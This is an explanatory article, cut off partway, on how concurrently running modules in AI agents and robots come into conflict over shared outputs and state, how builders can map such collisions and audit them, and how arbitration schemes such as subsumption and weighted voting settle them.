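# How parallel modules in AI agents resolve conflicts, and how their behaviour can be audited

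## What parallel modules are and why they conflict

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations, decides what to do and acts, with little human direction between steps. Most agents that rely on a large language model work in a single sequence, in which the model reads, reasons, acts, and reads the result before it reasons again. Others run several modules at the same time. A module is a component that runs on its own and can read, decide, send messages or act.

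*Project Sid* (Altera.AL, 2024) describes agents of this sort for the video game Minecraft. Each agent runs ten modules concurrently, including modules for planning, speech, movement and memory, and one that compares an action's expected result with the observed result. All the modules read from and write to a shared store called the Agent State. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a conflict in which an agent called Abby has chat and action modules that work independently. Another agent, Bob, asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her chat module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module selects "explore". Abby wanders off without giving Bob a pickaxe, and he may start mining as if he had one.

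Each of Abby's outputs is reasonable alone, but together they form a priority conflict, in which modules make incompatible demands at once and something must settle which prevails. A single model call that produces both the speech and the action could prevent this, but Altera.AL rejects that approach because it does not scale to an agent that must also control gaze, facial expression and individual limbs.

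A tool call is a structured request that a language model makes to read from or act on something outside itself, such as a file or a payment service. Shared state is data or an outside system that more than one module can read or change. A central controller decides what every other module does and when. An arbiter chooses among the commands that modules send, or combines them, but does not plan for them.

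### Two kinds of conflict

A command conflict occurs when two modules send incompatible commands to one output, such as a motor, a reply to a user, or a payment. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described behaviours "competing for the same actuator resources" on Attila, a six-legged robot with 23 actuators. One group of behaviours turned the robot over after a fall, and another behaviour kept its body parallel to the ground. Both drove the same actuators, so the robot could not follow both sets of commands at once.

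In a state conflict, the reads and writes of different modules interfere. This can do damage even when no two modules write to the same thing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong image, the packaged software from which a service starts. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of them, geo. A canary is a copy that later takes a small share of live traffic as a trial.

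Agent A listed the services and noted three faulty ones. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read geo's image, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the canary. Both agents reported success, but the cluster still had a canary on a known-bad image, idle until the next release would send users to it. This happened only because the two agents' steps were interleaved. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied a repaired image, and if B had finished before A started, A would have found and repaired all four faulty services.

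Agent A's list was a stale read, which is a value that a module still relies on after another module has changed it. The other common conflict is the lost update, in which a module silently overwrites a change it did not know about. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that load the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, treats parallel calls that only read as relatively safe and calls that write as the danger. In the canary example, however, A's listing only read, and it still did harm because B wrote while A depended on it.

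Conflicts between goals do not need a third category, because opposed goals have no effect until modules act on them, and the modules then conflict over an output or shared state. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot built from four independently scheduled modules. A user can change the destination while the robot is walking. The old and new errands are different goals, but the system only has to settle which motion command reaches the legs.

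*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example in software, where one request is for sorting that ignores letter case and another is for sorting in descending order. Two agents rewrite the same line, and each version works alone, but the versions clash when combined. Messages between modules also fit the scheme because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a mailbox that others can write to is shared state.

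Abby's example also fits. Her chat module answered "Sure thing!" based on an assumption about her next action. If the Agent State holds that action, this was a state conflict, because the action module had set a different value from the one the chat module assumed. If the answer had also triggered a command to hand over the pickaxe, that command and "explore" would have competed for control of her body. A builder can therefore look for conflicts in the outputs and the shared state without first listing every module's goals.

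### From one controller to none

Designs differ in how much they leave to a central component. In the most centralised designs, a controller splits the request into parts, assigns them, monitors progress and decides when to change the plan or stop. *InconLens* (2026) describes this as one of the most widely used arrangements for language-model agents. Commercial coding agents work this way when a main agent starts helpers, called sub-agents, and merges their results.

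In less centralized designs, modules run at their own pace and an arbiter steps in only when their commands conflict. The layer beneath HODAgent's four modules is such an arbiter. It prevents incompatible motions from running together and lets a stop command interrupt whatever is under way. *Project Sid* falls between a controller and an arbiter. Its remedy for Abby's problem is the Cognitive Controller, a module that makes the high-level decisions and broadcasts them to the others, but does not make fast modules wait for slow ones. In the least centralized designs, modules only exchange messages or share a memory. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, which runs a humanoid robot on more than twenty modules with no central control loop.

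Labels are a poor guide to how centralised a design is, and it is more useful to look at where a command becomes final. *Watch, Recall, Act* (Yi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-armed robot with "no separate planner, scheduler, or arbiter". Its modules for vision, memory and arm state update independently, but they all feed one model, which chooses the action of both arms, including whether one arm should wait to avoid a collision. The robot is therefore quite centralised in how it handles command conflicts.

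In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) expressed the scale as a number, *d*. At *d* = 0 a controller handles the whole request, and at *d* = 1 a decentralised network of agents does. For values between 0 and 1, a coordinator cuts the request into pieces and sends each piece to the network with probability *q*. When *d* is at most 0.5, the pieces are small and *q* = 2*d*. When *d* is above 0.5, the pieces are larger and *q* = 2*d* − 1. So *d* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.8 both send 60% of pieces to the network on average, but the pieces are larger at *d* = 0.8.

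In five of six test settings, some intermediate value gave higher mean accuracy than either endpoint. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests compared thirteen intermediate values with two endpoints over two or three repetitions, so the best intermediate value was more likely to come out ahead by chance. The tests also measured answers to reasoning questions, not collisions. They do suggest that the choice of value depends on the task, since no single value was best in every setting.

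Speed is the most obvious reason to drop the controller. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that a voice assistant has to listen while it thinks, and a monitoring agent has to react to a fault that appears while it is busy. When Yi and colleagues made their robot interrupt its current task to handle a new demand, instead of doing both at once, success on the combined task fell from 45% to 30%, and the rate at which the robot carried on with its original task fell from 76% to 41%. The robot kept its single action model throughout, so the gain came from running in parallel, not from removing the controller.

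A controller is also a single point of failure. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a main agent that gave twenty sub-agents parts of a program to rebuild and then waited for all of them. It assumed they had two hours, but the task allowed forty minutes. When time ran out, two sub-agents had reported back and five more had written usable files, but the main agent had not assembled or tested anything, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests. Without a controller, the failure of one module need not stop the others, and a new module only has to read from and write to the common store. Maruyama and colleagues claim both advantages for their design, based on how its modules are isolated. Their main trial, a 14-hour public exhibition, did not test the effect of shutting modules down.

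Without a central controller, the builder has no single place to inspect the system. A controller's messages also serve as a running summary of the whole system, which *InconLens* uses for diagnosis. A controller can also catch errors that pass through it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors were amplified 17.2 times in systems of independent agents and 4.4 times in systems whose central coordinator checked work before combining it. The independent agents exchanged nothing, so the larger figure reflects the absence of any check and is little evidence about modules that check one another.

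### What evidence from peer agents can show

Much of the recent evidence concerns peer agents, which are separate language-model agents that work at the same time on the same data or system. The two agents in the canary run were peers, and Lyu and colleagues say they study peer agents, "not a parent's subagents". Whether their findings apply to modules inside one agent depends on the finding.

State conflicts can arise between modules of one agent in much the same way as between separate agents. A stale read requires only a value that something else can change and enough time for the change to happen. Yang and colleagues observe that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes while a tool call finishes in milliseconds, which leaves a long gap between reading a value and acting on it. They limit their argument to agents that share changeable state during such gaps, and they count common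 memories, message buffers and the physical or simulated world as shared state. Modules of one agent share these too. The argument is weaker for modules that work on separate inputs, and for quick reflex modules like those in *Project Sid*, which run small networks and act on a reading almost at once.

Failure rates from groups of separate agents apply less well to the modules of one agent, because separate agents often have different goals or owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that serve different people, considers two parties whose legal agents draft a shared contract. Neither side may overwrite the other, and disputed clauses must go to human lawyers. In contrast, one builder normally controls all the modules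 of a single agent and can simply rank them.

Mediratta and colleagues tested agents on pairs of coding tasks that required incompatible edits to the same code, though a joint solution always existed. One agent with both tasks succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents, each unaware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time. Telling an agent that a peer existed made no significant difference, and a communication channel recovered only a small part of the loss. Modules that don't know each other's tasks may have similar trouble, but the builder of a modular agent can show every module the full request from the start. The 16% success rate is a poor forecast for modules built that way.

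The sub-agents that Li and colleagues studied are closer to modules, since they belong to one coding agent and serve one goal. Problems with shared state and merging were still one of the four main categories of failure. With sub-agents enabled, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% on short repair tasks but rose from 57.7% to 65.4% on building whole repositories from a description. A main agent coordinated all the sub-agents, so the study cannot show what happens without a coordinator.

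### Predictability, inspection and auditability

An agent is predictable to the extent that someone who knows its modules, the rules between them and the inputs can say in advance what it will do, regardless of the order in which the modules' steps run. Inspection means looking at the modules' states and messages to learn what the agent is doing. An agent is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule, and which component was responsible. An agent can have one of these without another. For example, if it settles conflicts by drawing lots, nobody can predict the outcome, but an auditor can reconstruct it if the agent records each draw.

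*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides auditability into five dimensions and distinguishes it from accountability. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its rules and can assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability makes this possible.

Logs alone are not enough for either. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If a rule requires a user's approval before the agent uses a certain tool, and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent obeyed, however many entries it has. In the canary run, a log of final reports would contain two successes, each accurate about that agent's own task. To find the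 fault, an auditor would need to know which image B read, when B read it, and that B built the canary from it.

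## Finding where modules can collide

A builder can find many possible collisions on paper, before any module runs. The work starts with a list of every module and every tool that each module can call. For each tool call the builder writes down a footprint, which is the set of things the call reads and the set of things it changes. Lyu and colleagues write these two sets as R(τ) and W(τ) for a call τ. Two calls conflict when

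W(τ₁) ∩ (R(τ₂) ∪ W(τ₂)) ≠ ∅,

or when the same holds with τ₁ and τ₂ swapped. In words, one call changes something that the other call reads or changes. Two calls that only read never conflict. The builder marks every pair of modules whose calls meet this condition, then asks how long each module reasons between reading and writing.

Outputs belong on the list too. Two modules that can drive the same motor or answer the same user both write to that output, so command conflicts appear on the map as pairs of writes.

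### Writing down the footprints

Footprints are hard to write down because they often can't be determined from the text of a call. A database query names the tables it uses, but a general program can touch almost anything. On a Kubernetes cluster, a command that submits a new configuration also triggers further changes by the cluster's control software. Lyu and colleagues therefore require whoever registers a tool to declare its footprint. Observing the agents' traffic is a weak substitute. They cite S-Bus, which uses each agent's web traffic to reconstruct what the agent has read, but could not detect 74% of the reads in one of its coding workloads.

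Reads need more care than writes. Language models search whole code repositories and list whole clusters before they settle on a plan. Each result stays in the model's context, the text it works from, and the model treats it as true until it reads again or receives a message that the data has changed. The builder therefore has to record everything a module has read and still relies on, which can include reads from the start of its task.

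The builder also has to choose how finely to divide the shared state. Yang and colleagues compare treating a file as one resource with treating each function in it as a separate one. Treating the whole file as one resource flags pairs that would never have clashed. Tracking each function separately can miss conflicts if the tool overwrites more than one function, as in the earlier lost update, where the agents edited different functions but each saved the whole file. The safe rule is to record everything the tool overwrites, even if the module meant to change only part of it.

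Lists are easy to get wrong in a similar way. A module that lists the files in a folder reads both which files are there and that there are no others. Another module that creates a file in that folder changes the list, even if it leaves every existing file alone.

### Why reasoning time widens the window

A read and a write can collide only if the write happens while the reader still relies on the old value. Language models reason slowly, so this period lasts far longer than in ordinary software.

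The longer a module takes between reading a value and writing its result, the more likely it is that another module will change the value in between. If other modules change the value at random moments, once a minute on average, the chance of at least one change within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/60). That is about 0.008% for a program that reads and writes within 5 milliseconds, about 39% for a model that reasons for 30 seconds, and about 86% for one that reasons for two minutes. Real changes are rarely so random, since modules working on the same request tend to be busy at the same time, which can make collisions more likely.

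The risk also grows with the number of values a module relies on. Under the same assumption, a module that relies on ten values, each changed once every ten minutes, runs the same risk as one that relies on a single value changed every minute. A faster model shortens the window, but a model that reads something at the start of an hour-long task and uses it at the end still has a window of an hour.

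The builder can use this to rank the marked pairs. Pairs where one module reads a value at the start of a long task and another changes it often should rank high, while pairs involving quick reflex modules can rank low.

### The canary case on the map

The canary case from the previous section shows what the map can reveal. Agent A repaired three services running a bad image, while agent B copied one of them, geo, into a canary. These are the footprints, with the times that Lyu and colleagues measured:

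| Time | Step | What the agent reads or relies on | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services | Every service's image, and which services exist | Nothing |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | Geo's image | Nothing |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | Geo's image, as read at 4.5 s | The canary, and so the list of services |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the services | Its list from the start | The images of geo, profile and reservation |

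There are two collisions here. At 6.1 seconds B changed the list that A had already read, and at 8.2 seconds A changed the image that B had already read.

Each collision restricts the serial orders that could explain the run. A read the list before B added to it, so A would have to come first, but B read geo's image before A repaired it, so B would have to come first. No serial order satisfies both restrictions. Database theorists draw each restriction as an arrow from one task to the other, and a loop of arrows warns that the result may be wrong. In this run it was wrong, because the canary was left on the bad image.

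The order of the steps matters more than the exact times. In another run of the same pair, under a scheme that notified B of the change, A repaired geo at 15.7 seconds. Running the agents together was faster, as the uncoordinated run took 31.8 seconds and the serial one took 50.2.

Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when it ran. That seems too strong. Agent A checked the cluster again before it finished and saw the new canary, but judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious agent could have looked at the canary's image and caught the fault. Still, a system that depends on an agent's suspicion can't guarantee that faults like this will be caught, and B had no second chance to catch this one unless it read geo's image again.

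A common precaution is to give each agent separate things to write. Claude Code's agent teams do this by prompting agents to work on separate sets of files. The canary run also followed this rule, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one. Separate writes prevent lost updates, because no two agents write the same thing, but they don't prevent one agent's write from colliding with another's read. Both collisions in the table are of that kind.

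The run also broke a rule that neither agent owned, namely that the canary should run the same image as geo. B's write made this true and A's made it false. A builder should list such rules next to the footprints, along with every module whose writes can affect them. Preventing the collision then requires ordering both the reads and the writes, for example with locks.

### Types of failure

Besides the stale read and the lost update, Yang and colleagues describe two failures that such collisions produce:

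- A stale correction: one agent sends out a plan and a second agent sends a correction, but a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives.
- A mismatch between message and world: an agent in Minecraft walks to a chest because a message promised wood there, after another agent has emptied the chest.

A stale correction is a stale read of a mailbox. The mismatch is close to a stale read too, because the message describes the world as it was earlier. To catch the mismatch on the map, the builder has to treat a message about the chest as a copy of the chest's contents, and that copy goes out of date when someone changes what's in the chest.

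These descriptions leave some questions open, such as how late the write must be and whether it counts if the new value equals the old one. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives definitions exact enough for a program to check. They assume that agents share a registry of available tools and a memory made of cells. Every operation has three phases. In the read phase, the agent records the values of some cells and the tools in the registry. In the generation phase, it works out what to write and which tool to call, which takes time. In the write phase, it commits all its changes to the shared memory at once. A log of completed operations serves as the clock.

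Stale-generation occurs when one agent's operation *i* reads a cell that another agent's operation *j* writes, with

read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*,

and the value that *i* read differs from the value that *j* wrote. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting the reservation. Meanwhile the user, through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th.

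In the canary run, the timing condition holds for A, because B added the canary after A listed the services but before A made its repairs. That result depends on the map including the list of services in A's reads, not just the three faulty services. The condition does not hold for B, because B had already created the canary when A changed geo's image.

Stale-generation can also occur in a serializable run. If the flight agent had finished before the user changed the date, the result would still have been a booking for the 14th and a trip record that gives the 21st. The run therefore matches a serial order, but not the one the user wanted. For pairs like this, the builder has to decide whether any serial order is acceptable or whether a correction must take effect before the next action.

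Khan's other three anomalies are:

- Phantom-tool: the agent's chosen tool is in the registry when it reads and gone when it writes. For example, an administrator withdraws a payment tool while the agent is drafting a payment.
- Causal-cascade: an operation stands although it relied on another operation that the system later cancelled. For example, a hotel booking survives after the system has undone the flight booking that fixed its dates.
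- Tool-effect reordering: an operation issues two or more changes in one order and the system carries them out in another. For example, a customer receives a confirmation email before the payment goes through.

The phantom-tool anomaly means that the map should include the tool registry as shared state. Causal-cascade means that the builder should note which writes the system can cancel and which modules might read them before they are cancelled. Tool-effect reordering needs only one agent, so comparing pairs of modules will not reveal it, and the builder also has to mark where the order of calls within a module matters. Khan reproduced this anomaly in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, in the component that runs tool calls. A fifth anomaly, split-view, arises when a system keeps several copies of its memory and two agents read different values of the same cell. Khan treats it separately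 because the model above has only one memory.

### How common are these failures?

Estimates of the share of failures caused by concurrency range from two-thirds to almost none. The high figures come from Yang and colleagues, who reinterpret two earlier studies. One is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a classification of failures called MAST and put 36.9% of failures in a category called inter-agent misalignment. Yang and colleagues attribute this category to stale reads and inconsistent state, and Lyu and colleagues also cite it as evidence of concurrency failures. Khan disagrees, arguing that classifications like MAST record other kinds of failure, such as repeated steps and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning.

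The labels support Khan. Cemri and colleagues examined records of more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types, six of which make up inter-agent misalignment. The largest of the six, at 13.98%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action. Failure to ask for clarification (11.65%) and drifting away from the task (7.15%) come next. Conversation resets, withheld information and ignored input from another agent together account for 4.16%.

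None of the six labels records whether another agent changed something between a read and a write. Stale reads might have caused some of these failures, for example when an agent drifts from the task because its information is old, but the labels can't show how often. The most common of the six, a mismatch within one agent, is unlikely to come from a stale read. The three MAST categories add up to 100%, so 36.9% is a share of the labels, not of the failed runs.

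*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes MAST as drawn from systems that share a workspace and an orchestrator, or central controller. The shared workspace makes collisions possible, but the controller may prevent many of them. One of the systems, MetaGPT, passes work along like an assembly line. MAST is therefore weak evidence about agents without a controller, however one reads its labels.

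Khan also looked for stale-generation in the MAST records directly. Khan's software could convert 600 of the 1,242 public records into reads and writes, and it found no cases in them. That puts an upper limit of 0.61% on the rate in records of this kind, at 95% confidence. Few of the 600 had one agent reading shared data that another later wrote, so there was little to find. The search left out the other 52% of the records, and it may have missed collisions in the 600 because the software named each cell partly after the tool that used it. If one tool read a file and a differently named tool changed it, the software could record the file as two separate cells.

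The other study that Yang and colleagues use is *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which splits the data for a calculation among 2 to 100 agents. The agents must exchange information until they all have the right answer. Yang and colleagues add two of the study's failure rates, 37.2% for premature submission and 29.9% for consensus failure, to get 67.1% of failures.

Adding the two percentages is wrong because they are shares of all the analysed runs, about 301, and 67 runs had both problems. Of the analysed runs, 153 succeeded and 148 failed, and 135 had at least one of the problems. If none of these 135 counted as a success, they make up about 91% of the failed runs, so the correct share would be higher than the one Yang and colleagues give.

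A larger share would help their case only if the two problems were collisions, and the descriptions in *Silo-Bench* suggest they were not. Premature submission means that an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered after contacting 28 of 100 agents and gave 208 when the answer was 114. It had too little data, but no one had changed the data it had. Yang and colleagues blame missing synchronization barriers, which are points where every agent must wait for the rest. The test already made agents act in rounds, with messages from one round visible in the next. Their diagnosis has some merit, because a rule that an agent may not answer until everyone has reported could still have helped. But the problem is a failure to wait rather than a conflict over shared state.

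Consensus failure means the agents submitted different final answers. In one run with 100 agents, 86 agreed on 146 and the others gave different values. Missing data or bad arithmetic can cause such disagreement as easily as a collision can. According to Liu and colleagues, the main weakness is in how agents reason about the information they have gathered.

*Silo-Bench* compared agents that exchanged direct messages, agents that broadcast to everyone, and agents that used shared files. All three models tested had lower success with shared files than with direct messages, by 1 to 7.4 percentage points. Collisions could explain part of this gap, but two of the three models did better with shared files than with broadcasts. The study did not count overwritten or outdated files, so the cause is unknown.

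Yang and colleagues concede that current benchmarks cannot separate concurrency failures from failures of ability, and they leave the measurement to future work. Their argument that collisions are possible and harmful does not depend on the percentages, which do not show that collisions cause a third or two-thirds of failures.

In direct experiments, the collision rate depended mostly on how the system shared data. Khan ran six sample designs, modelled on published templates for agent frameworks, 100 times each with the older model GPT-4o. Stale-generation occurred in 90 of 100 runs of the one design with a shared workspace, even though its agents took turns, and never in the other five. Lyu and colleagues built pairs of tasks to collide, because the original benchmark tasks never competed for the same object, and found that uncoordinated agents got a correct result in only 13% of trials.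 Neither result estimates the rate in deployed systems. Collisions do occur in real software, though. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, from a report that was still open.

A stale value also does no harm if the agent would have done the same thing with the new one. Khan tested this by rerunning agents on the same context with only the shared value changed. When agents assigned priorities to support tickets in a controlled task, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In records from the earlier experiments, where the agent had read a cell before anyone had filled it, the effect depended on the agent's job. A reviewer assessing a shared document changed its verdict in all 43 cases. An engineer who could also read the original ticket changed its solution in 18 of 33. An editor writing its own definition changed its decision in none of 100 cases.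 A builder with a long list of marked pairs can start with those where the agent reading the shared value has to judge it and has no other source for it.

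## Choosing which command reaches a shared output

If the map of possible collisions shows that two modules can command the same output, the builder needs a rule for what the output does when both issue commands. Roboticists tried several such rules in robots and simulated animals in the 1980s and 1990s, and the results show how each rule behaves.

### Fixed priority

Under the simplest rule, the builder ranks the modules in advance. When two of them issue commands, only the higher-ranked module's command takes effect.

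Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built such a ranking into the wiring of a wheeled robot and called the design the subsumption architecture. Each module is a finite-state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules run at their own pace, share no memory, and communicate only by sending messages along fixed connections that Brooks calls wires. They don't acknowledge the messages they receive, and each input holds only one, so a new message erases an older one that the module hasn't read yet. Brooks remarks that messages get lost quite often.

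Two kinds of wire settle conflicts between modules. An inhibiting wire ends at another module's output, and a message on it blocks everything the module sends from that output for a set time. A suppressing wire ends at another module's input, and a message on it replaces the usual messages to that input for a set time. The blocked messages are lost, and the module that sent them gets no notice.

Brooks built the robot in layers and debugged each one before adding the next. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it towards distant places. A higher layer can read a lower layer's data and suppress its messages, while the lower layer keeps running without any information about the layer above. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the suppression expires and the lower layer takes over again.

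Suppose the robot is wandering and comes near a wall to its northeast. With invented directions and strengths, the conflict runs like this:

1. Wander, a layer-1 module that picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, picks due north.
2. Feelforce, in layer 0, treats every object the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance. The wall pushes southwest, half as strongly as the heading pulls north.
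3. Runaway, in layer 0, reads only the force and sends a command to flee southwest.
4. Avoid, in layer 1, adds the force to Wander's heading. The sum points about 29 degrees west of north, and Avoid sends that as its command.
5. Both commands go to Turn, the layer-0 module that rotates the robot. Avoid's wire suppresses Runaway's there, with a time constant of 20, so Turn receives only Avoid's command.
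6. Turn rotates the robot and hands over to Forward, which drives it. Until the movement ends, Turn ignores all new headings.
7. Collide, in layer 0, halts Forward if an object appears dead ahead.

The wandering layer can outrank Runaway, the module that moves the robot away from obstacles, because Avoid's command already takes the wall into account. If Wander's heading had suppressed Runaway directly, the robot would have held its course with only Collide to protect it. No wire suppresses Collide, so layer 0 can stop the robot whatever the higher layers send.

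The robot ran for some hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. It could get stuck when a sonar error placed its goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled, and the remaining movement was too small for Avoid to send a command. The robot stood still until a layer-2 module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal.

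### Ranking many modules

Subsumption relies on the designer to keep the layers ranked. Gat argues in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that subsumption provides a way to override the message on a wire but does not enforce the layers. A designer can run a suppressing wire from a low layer to a high one, or let two modules suppress each other.

If a designer picks a winner separately for each pair of modules, the choices can form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding modules leaves more room for loops. With three modules, two of the eight possible combinations of winners are loops. With five, only 120 of the 1,024 combinations fit a single ranking, and the rest contain loops. Designers don't pick winners at random, so real loops should be rarer than these figures suggest, but the architecture has no check for them. When all the modules in a loop issue commands, the result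 can depend on which message arrives first. The designer can look for loops by drawing an arrow from winner to loser for each pair.

Gat also quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that even a small change to a low-level behaviour forced a redesign of the whole controller, because higher layers access the internal workings of lower ones. In Brooks's robot, for example, Avoid uses the force that Feelforce calculates, so changing that calculation also changes how the robot wanders. Hartley also found some rankings "completely artificial", and in some situations the lower layer should have won.

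In Brooks's example of changing priorities, a robot inspecting railway tracks should get off them when it hears a train. A fixed ranking can handle this if the escape module ranks highest and issues no commands until a train approaches. It works badly when two modules both issue commands constantly and their relative importance varies.

Gat suggests that such problems may have limited what subsumption could achieve. The most capable robot built this way, Herbert, fetched drink cans, but Gat knew of no record of it completing the task flawlessly. Two other robots, Tooth and Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing. Their higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. This comparison is weak evidence about the rule itself, because Gat concedes that Herbert had a much harder task and also developed a rival design himself. The next section describes language-model modules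 that have since been modelled on subsumption.

### Weighted voting

A fixed ranking discards everything in the losing command, even when the winning module would have accepted several alternatives. Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or DAMN, which steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles in the 1990s, kept that information. Every module scores every steering command from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). An arbiter then computes a total for each command *c*:

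total(*c*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*c*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*c*) + …

Here *v*ᵢ(*c*) is module *i*'s vote on command *c*, and *w*ᵢ is that module's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the command with the highest total wins.

When modules vote on every possible command, the avoidance module can vote for both a hard left and a hard right around an obstacle, and against the course between them. If one module instead requests only hard left and another only hard right, an arbiter that averages the two requests will steer straight into the obstacle.

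Before choosing a command, DAMN also smooths the totals by blending each one with those of neighbouring commands. It then fits a parabola through the highest total and its two neighbours and uses the peak as the steering command, which can lie between two listed commands. In one illustration, one module preferred a steering curvature of 0.040 and another preferred 0. The weighted sum peaked at 0.035, and smoothing and interpolation moved the final command to 0.033.

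The following invented example leaves smoothing out. A vehicle has an obstacle straight ahead on the road, and its goal lies to the left.

| | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Road following | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Goal seeking | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Total, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | **0.19** | 0.06 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
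| Total, weights 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.295 | −0.07 | −0.65 | 0.11 | **0.355** |

With the first set of weights the vehicle turns hard left, which is avoidance's second choice and goal seeking's first. With the second set it turns hard right. A fixed priority for avoidance also gives hard right, because the other two modules then have no influence. (Here avoidance ranks highest, whereas in Brooks's robot the wandering layer outranked Runaway.)

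Both sets give road following three times the weight of goal seeking. If that ratio stays the same, avoidance's weight alone determines the outcome. Hard right wins when the weight is above about 0.71, hard left between 0.49 and 0.71, and soft left between 0.27 and 0.49. Below 0.27 the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle, even though avoidance gave that course the lowest possible score, because the other votes in a weighted sum can outweigh a −1. A builder who wants avoidance to have a veto has to add one, for example by removing every command that avoidance scores below −0.5 before the arbiter adds up the votes.

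DAMN's designer considered it fairly insensitive to the exact weights. DAMN reached its goals and avoided obstacles with avoidance and goal seeking weighted 0.75 and 0.25, and again with 0.9 and 0.1. With the invented votes and no road following, hard left wins under both weightings. But when avoidance is weighted 0.9, hard left leads hard right by only 0.46 to 0.44, and at 0.91 hard right wins. Testing two settings successfully therefore doesn't establish how close a system is to such a switch.

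Near the point where the choice switches between left and right, a little sensor noise can make the vehicle alternate between the two. DAMN had modules to counter this, including one that voted against turning in the direction opposite to the current turn.

Votes can also be out of date. DAMN's modules vote at their own rates, perhaps ten times a second for a reflex and once every ten seconds for a route planner, and the arbiter adds up the latest vote from each. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle can travel 50 metres between two votes from the planner. Unless the arbiter discards old votes, it keeps counting a vote based on the vehicle's earlier position until the planner votes again.

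### Taking the lowest limit

DAMN handles speed with a separate arbiter and a simpler rule. Each speed module proposes the highest speed that meets its own constraint, and the arbiter takes the lowest. On flat ground, for example, the speed at which tyres start to slip in a turn is √(μ*gr*), where μ is the friction coefficient, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *r* is the radius of the turn. With μ = 0.5 and a radius of 10 metres, the limit is 7 metres per second. If the module that prevents tipping allows 9 and the operator allows 10, the arbiter sends 7.

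This rule suits speed because any speed below the lowest limit is also below all the others. Steering has no such order, since a gentler turn may hit an obstacle that a sharper one would avoid. The rule also depends on slower always being acceptable, which is false for a robot on a railway track with a train coming. And a single faulty module that reports a limit of zero stops the vehicle.

Separate arbiters for steering and speed must still coordinate, because a safe speed depends on how sharply the vehicle is turning. Many of DAMN's speed modules therefore read the steering arbiter's choice before they vote. Others use the vehicle's actual turn, which is more accurate but introduces a delay.

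### Priorities that shift with the situation

Fixed rankings and fixed weights don't adapt when the agent's circumstances change. DAMN could use an extra module, the mode manager, to change the weights during a mission, but the builder must then decide in advance which weights suit each situation.

Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, proposed letting priorities emerge from how the modules interact. Each module has an activation level, a number that rises and falls with the agent's goals, its surroundings and the activation of other modules. Researchers call this spreading activation. Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, explains it with an agent that has to sand a board. Its modules include ones for picking up the board, sanding it and putting it down. For each module, the builder lists the conditions it needs, those it makes true and those it makes false.

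At every step the network updates the activation levels:

- What the agent observes raises modules whose conditions hold. A board within reach and an empty hand raise "pick up board".
- Goals raise modules that would achieve them, in proportion to each goal's strength. The goal of a sanded board raises "sand board". Goals already achieved lower any module that would undo them.
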